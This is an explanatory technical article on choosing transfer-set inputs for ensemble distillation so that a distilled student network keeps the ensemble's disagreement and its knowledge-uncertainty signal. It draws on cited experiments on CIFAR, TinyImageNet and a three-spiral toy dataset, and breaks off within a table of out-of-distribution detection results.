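# Choosing the inputs for ensemble distillation so that the student keeps the ensemble's disagreement

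## Ensembles, disagreement and distillation

Ensemble distillation is a machine-learning method for replacing a group of neural networks with a single network that needs less computation. The group, or ensemble, consists of several networks (its members) that learn the same task separately, and its prediction is the average of theirs. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than single networks. Their members also tend to predict different things on an unfamiliar input. The size of this difference is called their disagreement, and more disagreement is a reason to trust the prediction less. A single network lacks this signal. However, an ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation of one network for every prediction. Distillation avoids this extra computation by training one network, the student, to imitate the ensemble, its teacher.

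To train a student to imitate an ensemble, researchers choose a set of inputs, run the ensemble on them and record its predictions. The inputs and predictions together make up the transfer set. Most people reuse the ensemble's training inputs, and the student then keeps most of the ensemble's accuracy but loses much of its disagreement. The main experiments with other inputs date from 2019 to 2022. Researchers added unlabeled images from elsewhere, altered the training images slightly, blended pairs of them, or used predictions for held-out images. Others kept the training inputs and changed the student.

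### Why the members differ

The usual recipe for an ensemble is short. As Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set it out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, every member trains on the whole training set, and only the random starting weights and the order of the examples change from one member to the next. With $M$ members, the ensemble's prediction for an input $x$ is

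$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. In the same study, giving each member its own random resample of the training data to make the members more different worsened the results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

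Random starts are enough to make the members disagree, even though they all minimize the same loss on the same data, because that loss has many separate low regions and the starting point largely decides where a network ends up. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy with nearly orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed far more than those of networks from a single training run. On photographs of street numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each network's prediction with the group's average, was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for networks from one run. It was 0.034 for networks whose weights came from a simple Gaussian around one solution.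 Varying the starting weights or the data order alone also produced differences, and the starting weights had the larger effect. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also reports that the members of a standard ensemble reliably converge to different basins of the loss.

### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A classifier may hesitate between classes because the input is ambiguous. A smudged digit can look equally like a 4 and a 9, and no further training would settle it. This is data uncertainty. It may also hesitate because the training data contained nothing like the input, and this is knowledge uncertainty. A single network's output mixes the two. An ensemble can separate them, and the tool for doing so is entropy,

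$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use the decomposition

$$\underbrace{U(x)}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} .$$

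If one member of a two-member ensemble predicts (0.9, 0.1) over two classes and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the knowledge uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same as before, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the knowledge uncertainty is zero. Someone who sees only the average therefore cannot tell the smudged digit from the unfamiliar object.

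The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$, measures how poorly a distribution $q$ approximates $p$. The knowledge uncertainty $U(x)$ also equals the KL divergence of each member from the ensemble's average, averaged over the members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of those divergences, which is $M$ times $U(x)$. Studies that report "diversity", "mutual information" or "disagreement" are therefore often reporting closely related quantities.

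Disagreement among an ensemble's members is evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but the members can also agree on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike the training images, but they agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. When all members make the same mistake, the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty is zero, and a student that copied the ensemble perfectly would have zero knowledge uncertainty on that input too.

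### What the student can learn to output

The simplest objective is average distillation, which trains the student to match the ensemble's mean prediction. Writing $q(\cdot\mid x)$ for the student's output and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the transfer inputs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_i)\big).$$

The well-known version comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A network turns its raw scores, or logits, $z_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Hinton and colleagues first divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$, so that $p_c=e^{z_c/\tau}/\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}$. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. For an image of a 2, a confident teacher may give a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. These small probabilities reflect how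 the classes resemble one another, but they barely affect the loss until the temperature raises them. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction cannot represent disagreement between members. Its target is (0.5, 0.5) for both pairs in the worked example, so a perfect student gives the same output for both, whatever transfer inputs are chosen. It can preserve total uncertainty, because the average is flat when members confidently predict different classes. A student that reproduces this flat average on unfamiliar inputs still gives a useful warning, but it gives the same warning for an ambiguous input such as a smudged digit.

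Distribution distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed, has the student output a distribution over predictions. Theirs is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. For $K$ classes the student outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, the concentrations, each the exponential of a logit. Let $\alpha_0$ be their sum. The mean prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$ controls the spread: a large value means that the imagined members cluster tightly around the mean. Training maximizes the likelihood of the real members' predictions under this distribution. If member $m$ gives class $c$ the probability $\pi_c^{(m)}$, the loss for one transfer input is

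$$L_{\text{Dir}}=-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_{c}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c}(\alpha_c-1)\ln\pi_c^{(m)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and the full loss averages this over the transfer set. To read knowledge uncertainty from such a Dirichlet student, one again subtracts the expected entropy of a prediction from the entropy of the mean prediction. For a Dirichlet this has a closed form,

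$$U(x)=-\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}-\psi(\alpha_c+1)+\psi(\alpha_0+1)\Big),$$

with $\psi$ the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. Concentrations of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but their knowledge uncertainties are 0.19 and 0.0025 nats.

A Dirichlet student can therefore separate the two pairs, though it distorts the first one. The Dirichlet that best fits members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has both concentrations near 0.65 and a knowledge uncertainty of about 0.26 nats, compared with the true 0.37. A Dirichlet cannot place all its weight on two opposed points, so some of it falls between them. Malinin and colleagues warn that the Dirichlet family may be too limited to capture everything an ensemble does.

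The remaining option, one-to-one distillation, gives the student as many branches as the ensemble has members and trains branch $j$ to copy member $j$. In the form that Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, use, the loss for an input $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{one}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big\{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,q_j(x)\big)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_j^{\tau}(x),q_j^{\tau}(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

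Here $\mathrm{CE}(a,b)=-\sum_c a_c\ln b_c$ is the cross-entropy, the superscript marks predictions at temperature $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the teacher relative to the label. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperature. The formula for an ensemble's knowledge uncertainty also applies to the branches, whose predictions don't have to take a particular form.

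It is hard to make the branches differ without using as many resources as separate networks. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) points out that a student whose branches split only at the output layer may struggle to reproduce each member in detail, and that splitting earlier takes more computation. BatchEnsemble (Wen and colleagues, 2020) is a compromise that recurs in the experiments. All branches share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and branch $j$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by the outer product of two vectors, $r_j s_j^{\top}$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each branch adds 2,000, so four branches need 1,008,000 weights, while four separate networks need four million. This saves memory rather than computation, since every branch still has to process the input.

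Distribution distillation and one-to-one distillation both let a student represent disagreement, but the student can only learn the disagreement that the members show on the transfer set. If the members make the same predictions on every transfer input, as they nearly do on their training images, the correct Dirichlet is sharply concentrated and the correct branch outputs are identical.

### Where the transfer set came from

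Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the method in 2006 as model compression. They trained small networks on unlabeled inputs that the ensemble had scored, rather than reusing the training data. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that these networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. When fresh inputs were lacking, Buciluă and colleagues generated synthetic ones with a procedure named MUNGE, according to *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Fusi and Mackey, 2018).

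Ba and Caruana cautioned against using the training inputs because the teacher has probably overfitted them, so its outputs there are a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. In a speech experiment they had no spare recordings and reused the 1.1 million training points, which they said reduced accuracy somewhat. For CIFAR-10 they added a million images from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from.

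Hinton and colleagues allowed for either choice in 2015 and reported that the original training set "works well". Their evidence concerned accuracy. In speech recognition, a student trained on an ensemble of ten networks kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in classifying short frames of sound. In another test, they removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits. After a correction to one bias term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of 3 that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Results like these made it reasonable to stop worrying about the transfer set, and reusing the training set became the common practice.

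Reusing the training inputs for distillation can hurt the student even when only accuracy matters. Liu and colleagues compressed a forest of 500 decision trees into a single tree on a task of predicting which web pages stay relevant. They scored it by AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and the forest reached 0.889. The tree scored 0.856 when it learned from the training inputs, 0.878 with MUNGE's synthetic inputs and 0.882 with inputs from a generative network. They also stated the principle behind later experiments with transfer inputs, which is that the teacher can label any input, so labels are limited only by the number of queries one can run, whereas in ordinary learning they are scarce because they have to be collected from the world.

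Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, were the first in this line of work to tie the choice of inputs to uncertainty. They wanted reliable probabilities away from the training data and noted that the student's inputs determine where it will be accurate. Their teacher averaged the predictions of many sets of weights from one noisy training run, and they trained the student by average distillation. On a toy problem with 20 training points in the plane, they drew the student's inputs uniformly from a large square around the data. An ordinary network was almost certain of its answer even far from any training point, and its KL divergence from a slow but accurate reference calculation was 0.246. The best student's divergence was 0.009, close to the teacher's 0.007.

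Nobody can cover the space of images uniformly, however. For handwritten digits, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to training images whose pixel values ran from 0 to about 2, which hardly changes the images. The student improved on an ordinary network's average log-likelihood (−0.0502 against −0.0613) but fell short of the teacher's −0.0419. The later work took up the question of how to get inputs for images that do what the uniform square did for the toy problem.

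### Two tests of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a model's uncertainty is higher on inputs from a source other than the training data, such as images of street numbers given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. The usual metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The uncertainty score may be the entropy of the prediction or the knowledge uncertainty.

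The other test concerns dataset shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. These images still have correct labels, so one can ask whether the model is calibrated, meaning that of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence about 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure this by sorting $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_S$ of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

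$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big| ,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a group and conf its average confidence. If 60 of those 100 predictions are right, the group's gap is 0.2. ECE has a loophole, which Ovadia and colleagues point out: a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated and useless. Studies therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p(y_i\mid x_i)$ over the correct labels. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so NLL punishes confident errors as well as empty caution.

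Temperature scaling also improves calibration and takes little compute, so any gain from distillation should be compared with it. It divides a trained network's logits by one constant, $z\mapsto z/T$ in the notation of *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), with $T$ fitted on held-out data. The predicted classes do not change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends examining models after temperature scaling as well as before, because differences in overall confidence can otherwise hide the trends between them.

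A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of ordinary images and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every input, familiar or not. Its ECE on ordinary images is zero, but its AUROC is 50%. If its confidence is instead 0.99 on every ordinary image and 0.95 on every street number, its AUROC is 100%, but its ECE on ordinary images is 0.19.

ECE and NLL depend only on the mean prediction, so two students with the same means but very different disagreement get identical calibration scores. Their AUROCs can still differ widely if the detector uses knowledge uncertainty. A student distilled from the ensemble's average prediction could in principle match its teacher's calibration on blurred images exactly and still retain none of the ensemble's disagreement.

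In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, the two tests ranked the methods differently. Temperature scaling gave low ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the error rose sharply as the corruptions grew stronger, and ensembles of ten networks were better calibrated under heavy shift. On images of street numbers, however, the temperature-scaled network had the highest entropy of all the methods, including ensembles. The ensembles' advantage under shift did not come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. Five members were enough to get most of that advantage.

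## Why training inputs hide the disagreement

A student that learns only from the ensemble's training inputs can lose the disagreement in two ways. The members have usually fitted those inputs almost perfectly, so they make nearly the same predictions on them and the student has little disagreement to copy. The distillation loss is also averaged only over the transfer set, so it does not constrain the student's output on other inputs. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

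### Near-identical predictions on the training images

In *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022) measured how much more the members agree on images they have trained on than on other images. They built ensembles of 120 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and STL-10 (ten classes, with only 500 labeled images per class). They defined agreement as the probability that two different members pick the same class for the same image.

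| Dataset | Agreement, training images | Agreement, test images | Ensemble accuracy, training | Ensemble accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 72.0% | 99.95% | 77.8% |
| STL-10 | 98.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 86.1% | 99.97% | 94.4% |

On CIFAR-100, two members pick different classes on 2.5% of the training images and 28.0% of the test images, a factor of eleven. The factor is about seven for STL-10 but only 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Two members that disagree cannot both be right, so the average CIFAR-10 member must have been wrong on at least 4% of its training images, though the ensemble was almost never wrong. Penso and colleagues drew the members with a sampling method that adds noise during training, which they note gives slightly more diversity on the training images than ordinary training from different random starts. The members of a standard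 ensemble should therefore agree on the training images even more than the table shows.

Agreement counts only the top class, while the student learns from all the probabilities. These can't differ much either once the members fit the data. Suppose every member gives the correct class a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Their average then does so too, and since knowledge uncertainty cannot exceed total uncertainty,

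$$U(x)\le H(\bar p)\le -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\ln(K-1)$$

for $K$ classes and small $\varepsilon$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.001$ the bound is 0.010 nats, compared with 0.37 for the two opposed members in the earlier example. Ordinary training reaches this range. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained networks on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The networks had a training accuracy of 99.98% and an average training loss of 0.0014. An ensemble of them could have an average knowledge uncertainty of at most about 0.02 nats on its training images. On test images the same networks were right only 61% of the time. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) concludes that distribution distillation is useful only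 when the members are not overconfident and do differ in their predictions.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether a teacher that closely fits its training data passes on less to its student. They used single teachers rather than ensembles, and gave each student its teacher's architecture and starting weights. A control network with the same starting weights learned from the labels alone. If distillation transfers anything particular to the teacher, the student should match the teacher more closely than the control does. With the teacher that reached 99.98% training accuracy, the student was barely closer, picking a different class from the teacher on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for the control. The researchers then trained new teachers with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images. The teachers' training accuracy fell to 84%, while their test accuracy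 rose to 64%. The student now differed from its teacher on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the control.

This supports the idea that a teacher can pass something on only if it fits its data imperfectly. But the students also trained on distorted images, so the experiment changed both the inputs and the fit. Much of what the student learned was the teacher's errors. Its agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions rose about 12 percentage points above the control's, far more than its agreement with the right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety problem. A student that should reproduce an ensemble's disagreement has to copy some errors, because two members can pick different classes only where at least one of them is wrong.

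*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) provides similar evidence from classifiers that identify which kind of particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. Every student agreed with the teacher on the inputs where the teacher was most confident, even if the student had not learned from it. Distillation brought students closer to the teacher only on the other inputs.

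Raising the distillation temperature magnifies small probabilities, so it might recover some of the hidden differences, but the evidence is mixed. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the teacher put nearly all its probability on one class, and the temperature determined how much of its particular behavior reached the student. None of it transferred at the temperature that gave the best accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced transfer. This may be because the loss they write down lacks the factor $\tau^2$, so a higher temperature also weakened the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

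Ordinary augmentation, such as shifting or flipping the images, helps only if the ensemble is run on the altered images. For photographs, Malinin and colleagues recorded the ensemble's predictions on the original training images and paired them with shifted, flipped and rotated copies. A student trained on these pairs learns to repeat the members' near-unanimous predictions for the originals, even on copies where the members would have disagreed.

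### Nothing fixes the student's output elsewhere

A small made-up example illustrates the other problem. Three teachers predict a number from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$f_a(x)=x_1+a\,x_2,\qquad a\in\{-1,0,1\}.$$

Their mean is $x_1$ and their variance is

$$\tfrac13\big[(-x_2)^2+0^2+x_2^2\big]=\tfrac23x_2^2 .$$

Suppose every training input has $x_2=0$. All three teachers then output $x_1$, so their variance is zero. If the student outputs a variance of $c\,x_2^2$, with $c$ learned in training, this is also zero on every training input, and the loss is the same for every $c$. When $x_2\neq 0$, however, a student with $c=0$ still predicts no disagreement, and one with $c=50$ greatly exaggerates it. Adding one training input with $x_2=1$ determines $c$. The teachers predict $x_1-1$, $x_1$ and $x_1+1$ there, with a variance of 2/3, so the student must have $c=2/3$ to match them.

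In this example the teachers also agree perfectly on the training inputs, so both problems are present. If the teachers instead predict $x_1+a(1+x_2)$, they disagree on every training input, with a variance of 2/3, and only the missing constraint remains. A student whose variance is $\tfrac23(1+c\,x_2)^2$ matches the teachers on these inputs for every $c$, so its variance elsewhere is as undetermined as before. Disagreement on the transfer set is therefore not enough if the set covers too little of the input space.

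For the original teachers, an added input with $x_2=0.001$ determines $c$ in principle, but the target variance is only 0.00000067, and an error of one millionth in the fitted variance would change $c$ by 1. A transfer set of training images with barely visible changes may cause much the same problem for a student.

One added input was enough because the student's variance had only one unknown. If the variance were $c\,x_2^2+d\,x_2^4$, the input at $x_2=1$ would determine only the sum, $c+d=2/3$. It takes more inputs to determine the behavior of a more flexible student, and a deep network is very flexible.

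Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. The teacher has a weight vector $w_*$ with $d$ entries, and the student starts from zero and learns by gradient descent in very small steps. With at least $d$ transfer inputs in general position, the student recovers $w_*$ exactly. With fewer, it converges to

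$$\hat w=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}w_* ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the transfer inputs. This is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the inputs span. The reason is simple: each gradient step is a weighted sum of the transfer inputs, so the student's weights cannot move in a direction that none of the inputs contains. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the result for a student that starts at any $w_0$. With $P_X$ for the projection,

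$$\hat w=w_0+P_X(w_*-w_0).$$

In directions missing from the inputs, the student keeps the weights it started with.

The same argument applies to a student with three branches that each copy one of the three teachers above. If $x_2$ is zero in every training input, each branch keeps its initial weight on $x_2$. The branches will then disagree about an input with $x_2=1$ if their initial weights were random and different, and agree if those weights were all zero. The teachers don't affect the result in either case. A student's branches can therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs without having learned this from the ensemble.

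The theorem doesn't predict when this will happen with photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images, which would normally be plenty to determine a linear student. But deep networks can represent so many functions that two of them may match on all 50,000 images and still differ on other inputs.

### The three-spiral experiment

Malinin and colleagues showed the effect with real networks on an artificial dataset. The inputs are points in the plane, arranged in three spiral arms, one for each class, that start at a common center. The arms get noisier and farther apart toward the outside, and the classes overlap in some places. They trained 100 networks, each from a different random start, on 1,000 points per class. They then trained a Dirichlet student on the same points and mapped its uncertainty over the plane.

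Near the data, the student correctly predicted data uncertainty where the arms overlap and separated it from knowledge uncertainty. Farther out, the maps had dark holes, regions without training points where the student's knowledge uncertainty was low but the ensemble's was high. The student did learn the ambiguity between the arms, so its targets were not all near-certain. The holes probably arose mainly because nothing constrained the student away from the training points. The Dirichlet output may have made them worse. Each concentration is the exponential of a logit, so if a logit keeps rising with distance from the data, $\alpha_0$ grows exponentially and the student becomes extremely certain.

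To fix this, they sampled a thick ring of points far from the spirals and added the points, with the ensemble's predictions on them, to the transfer set. The student trained with the ring no longer had the holes.

Adding the ring barely changed test accuracy. The Dirichlet student misclassified 12.47% of the test points without the ring and 12.50% with it, a difference of about one point in a test set of 3,000. A student trained by average distillation misclassified 12.39% without the ring and 12.41% with it. For comparison, the average single network misclassified 13.21% and the ensemble 12.37%. Comparing the Dirichlet students by error rate alone would slightly favor the one trained without the ring, even though it has the holes.

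Malinin and colleagues judged the repair visually, by comparing maps, and did not report a detection score for this dataset. The added points also covered the outer region where the student had failed, so the experiment does not test whether a student trained on one kind of unfamiliar input will recognize another.

A ring works in the plane because it can surround the data. With 36 evenly spaced points on a circle, every direction is within 5 degrees of a point. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random directions are typically within a degree or so of a right angle, so adding an image in one direction provides little information about the others. The number of images needed to surround the data grows exponentially with the dimension, and most of them would look like static, whereas the unfamiliar inputs that a classifier meets in practice are usually photographs. With images,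 one therefore has to pick a small part of the unfamiliar space and hope that the student generalizes from it.

### Students that do not fit their transfer set

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that the student often does not match its teacher on the transfer set, although the explanation so far has assumed that it does. They compared two possible reasons why students differ from their teachers on test images. Either the transfer set does not determine the right student, or training fails to find it. Their students learned the ensemble's average prediction, without labels.

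The first experiments varied the inputs. With a small network on handwritten digits, extra images were enough. The teacher had trained on only 200 digits, and a student given hundreds of thousands of transfer images agreed with it on over 99% of the test set. Extra inputs helped much less on CIFAR-100, where the teacher was an ensemble of five larger networks. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement at a temperature of 4, and blending pairs of images, the best of many alternatives, gave 86%. Adding noise or images from another source made the student worse than the baseline on every measure. Students trained to imitate a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, which means that much of the 86% arises because good classifiers tend to give the same answers.

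Stanton and colleagues also split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the ensemble on one half. They then trained one student on the ensemble's predictions for that half and another on its predictions for the unused half. The second student matched the ensemble better on test images and was better calibrated, which fits the idea that predictions on memorized images are poor targets. The gain was small, though, and the second student was less accurate than the first.

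The larger obstacle was optimization. With plain crops and flips, the larger students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the transfer set. With rotations, vertical flips or color changes, the match fell to between 80% and 90%, and with all three together to 60% for a student with the same architecture as its single teacher. Longer training helped only a little. In a simpler test with a smaller network, agreement on the transfer set was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Copying the teacher's weights would have given a perfect match, but training reached that solution only when the student's starting weights were a mixture with a large enough share of the teacher's final weights. The threshold was somewhere between 25% and 37.5%.

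Stanton and colleagues concluded that the choice of inputs is not the main reason for the mismatch. This does not contradict the spiral experiment, because they measured agreement with the average prediction on ordinary test images, and the ring made almost no difference on ordinary test points either. The ring helped with the student's disagreement far from the data, which they did not measure. Their results do show a drawback of adding inputs. More varied inputs determine the student's behavior more completely, but they are also harder to fit, and a student that fails to fit them gains little from them. Adding them could still be worthwhile on CIFAR-100, where the student with all three changes combined had the worst match on its transfer set but a better match on test images than some students that had fitted their transfer sets more closely.

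The student also needs enough capacity. In the toy problem of Korattikara and colleagues, a student with 140 parameters came close to its teacher. A student with 40 parameters and one fewer layer, trained on the same kind of inputs, was more than three times as far from the reference calculation. Dang and colleagues prove that in the linear case, a restricted student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that both the inputs and the student's own form allow.

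Later work confirmed that the match is imperfect, even very close to familiar images. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a handwritten 3 that teacher and student both classify correctly. After a tiny change to the image, the student classifies it as an 8. After another, both still choose 3 but with very different confidence. A deliberate search found these changes, so they show that such points exist near the data but not that they are common. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared teacher and student again, using training sets of different sizes. Agreement on test data was always below 100%, although the students that moved closest to their teachers also tended to gain the most accuracy from distillation.

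## Adding unlabeled images from another dataset

In the spiral experiment, adding a ring of extra points around the training data fixed the student, but no one can construct such a ring for photographs. Malinin and colleagues therefore took the extra inputs for their image experiments from a second dataset. These auxiliary images need no labels, because the student learns to match the ensemble's predictions for them.

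### The ensembles and their auxiliary images

Malinin and colleagues trained a standard ensemble of 100 networks on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. All the networks, including the students, were variants of VGG-16, an older image classifier chosen to keep the setup simple. They distilled each ensemble into a Dirichlet student and an average-distilled student. They trained each kind of student once on the training images alone and once on a transfer set that added auxiliary images. The auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 ensemble, and from CIFAR-10 for the other two. Training used the same loss for all images and did not mark which dataset an image came from.

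Few people could afford to train 100 networks, but the method doesn't seem to need that many. When Malinin and colleagues varied the ensemble size, Dirichlet students did better with 20 members than with 5, and more than 20 brought no clear gain.

Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, trained a student only on CIFAR-100 images, with a single CIFAR-10 classifier as the teacher. The two datasets have no classes in common, yet the student classified 79.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the teacher's 84.7%. As with the missing 3s in the test by Hinton and colleagues, the student learned from the resemblances in the teacher's probabilities. Menghani and Ravi measured only accuracy, but their result also matters for uncertainty, because an auxiliary set of this kind supplies both images on which the ensemble members disagree and more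 practice on the ordinary classes. An experiment that only adds such a set cannot separate these two effects.

### Temperature annealing

The Dirichlet students did not train well until Malinin and colleagues changed the temperature during training. On training images, the ensemble members put nearly all their probability on one class, so the targets sit at the corners of the space of possible predictions. An untrained Dirichlet student has most of its density near the center, so the two distributions barely overlap, which makes the loss hard to minimize.

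Their solution was to divide both the members' and the student's logits by a temperature $T$, so that the student's concentrations became $\alpha_c=e^{z_c/T}$. Suppose a member gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.999 and splits the remainder evenly. At $T=10$, the 0.999 falls to 0.22 and the probability of each other class rises to 0.087, so the target is close to the center of the simplex. Raising the temperature also brings the members' predictions closer together, so a narrow Dirichlet fits them better.

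However, the student is supposed to learn the differences between the members, so the temperature has to come down again. For CIFAR-10 they held it at 10 for the first 30 passes through the data, lowered it steadily to 1 over the next 30, and left it at 1 for the last 30. A starting temperature of at least 5 was necessary on both CIFAR datasets, and going from 10 to 20 made no significant difference. Average distillation, by contrast, was most accurate at a fixed temperature of 2.5, and annealing made it worse.

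The Dirichlet loss contains the logarithm of every member's probability for every class, which is undefined if a tiny probability rounds to zero. Malinin and colleagues therefore mixed the uniform distribution into each prediction with a weight of 0.0001.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The detection test used images from datasets that the students had not trained on, including LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The table gives the AUROC in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the AUROC with total uncertainty as the score, and the second is with knowledge uncertainty. Single networks and average-distilled students can provide only total uncertainty.

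| Trained on | OOD images | Single network | Ensemble | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet, auxiliary images added | Average-distilled student | Average-distilled, auxiliary images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3 | 94.5 / 94.4 | 91.5 / 92.2 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.8 / 91.4 | 88.6 / 88.8 | 91.3 / 90.6 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6 | 82.4 / 88.4 | 80.6 / 83.8 | 83.6 / 86.5 | 73.8 | 80.6 |
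| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 76.6 / 81.7 | 74.4 / 77.2 | 77.7 / 80.5 | 68.5 | 74.2 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 67.5 | 69.7 / 69.3 | 69.6 / 70.4 | 69.2 / 70.3 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 75.2 / 78.8 | 74.8 / 76.7 | 74.1 / 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

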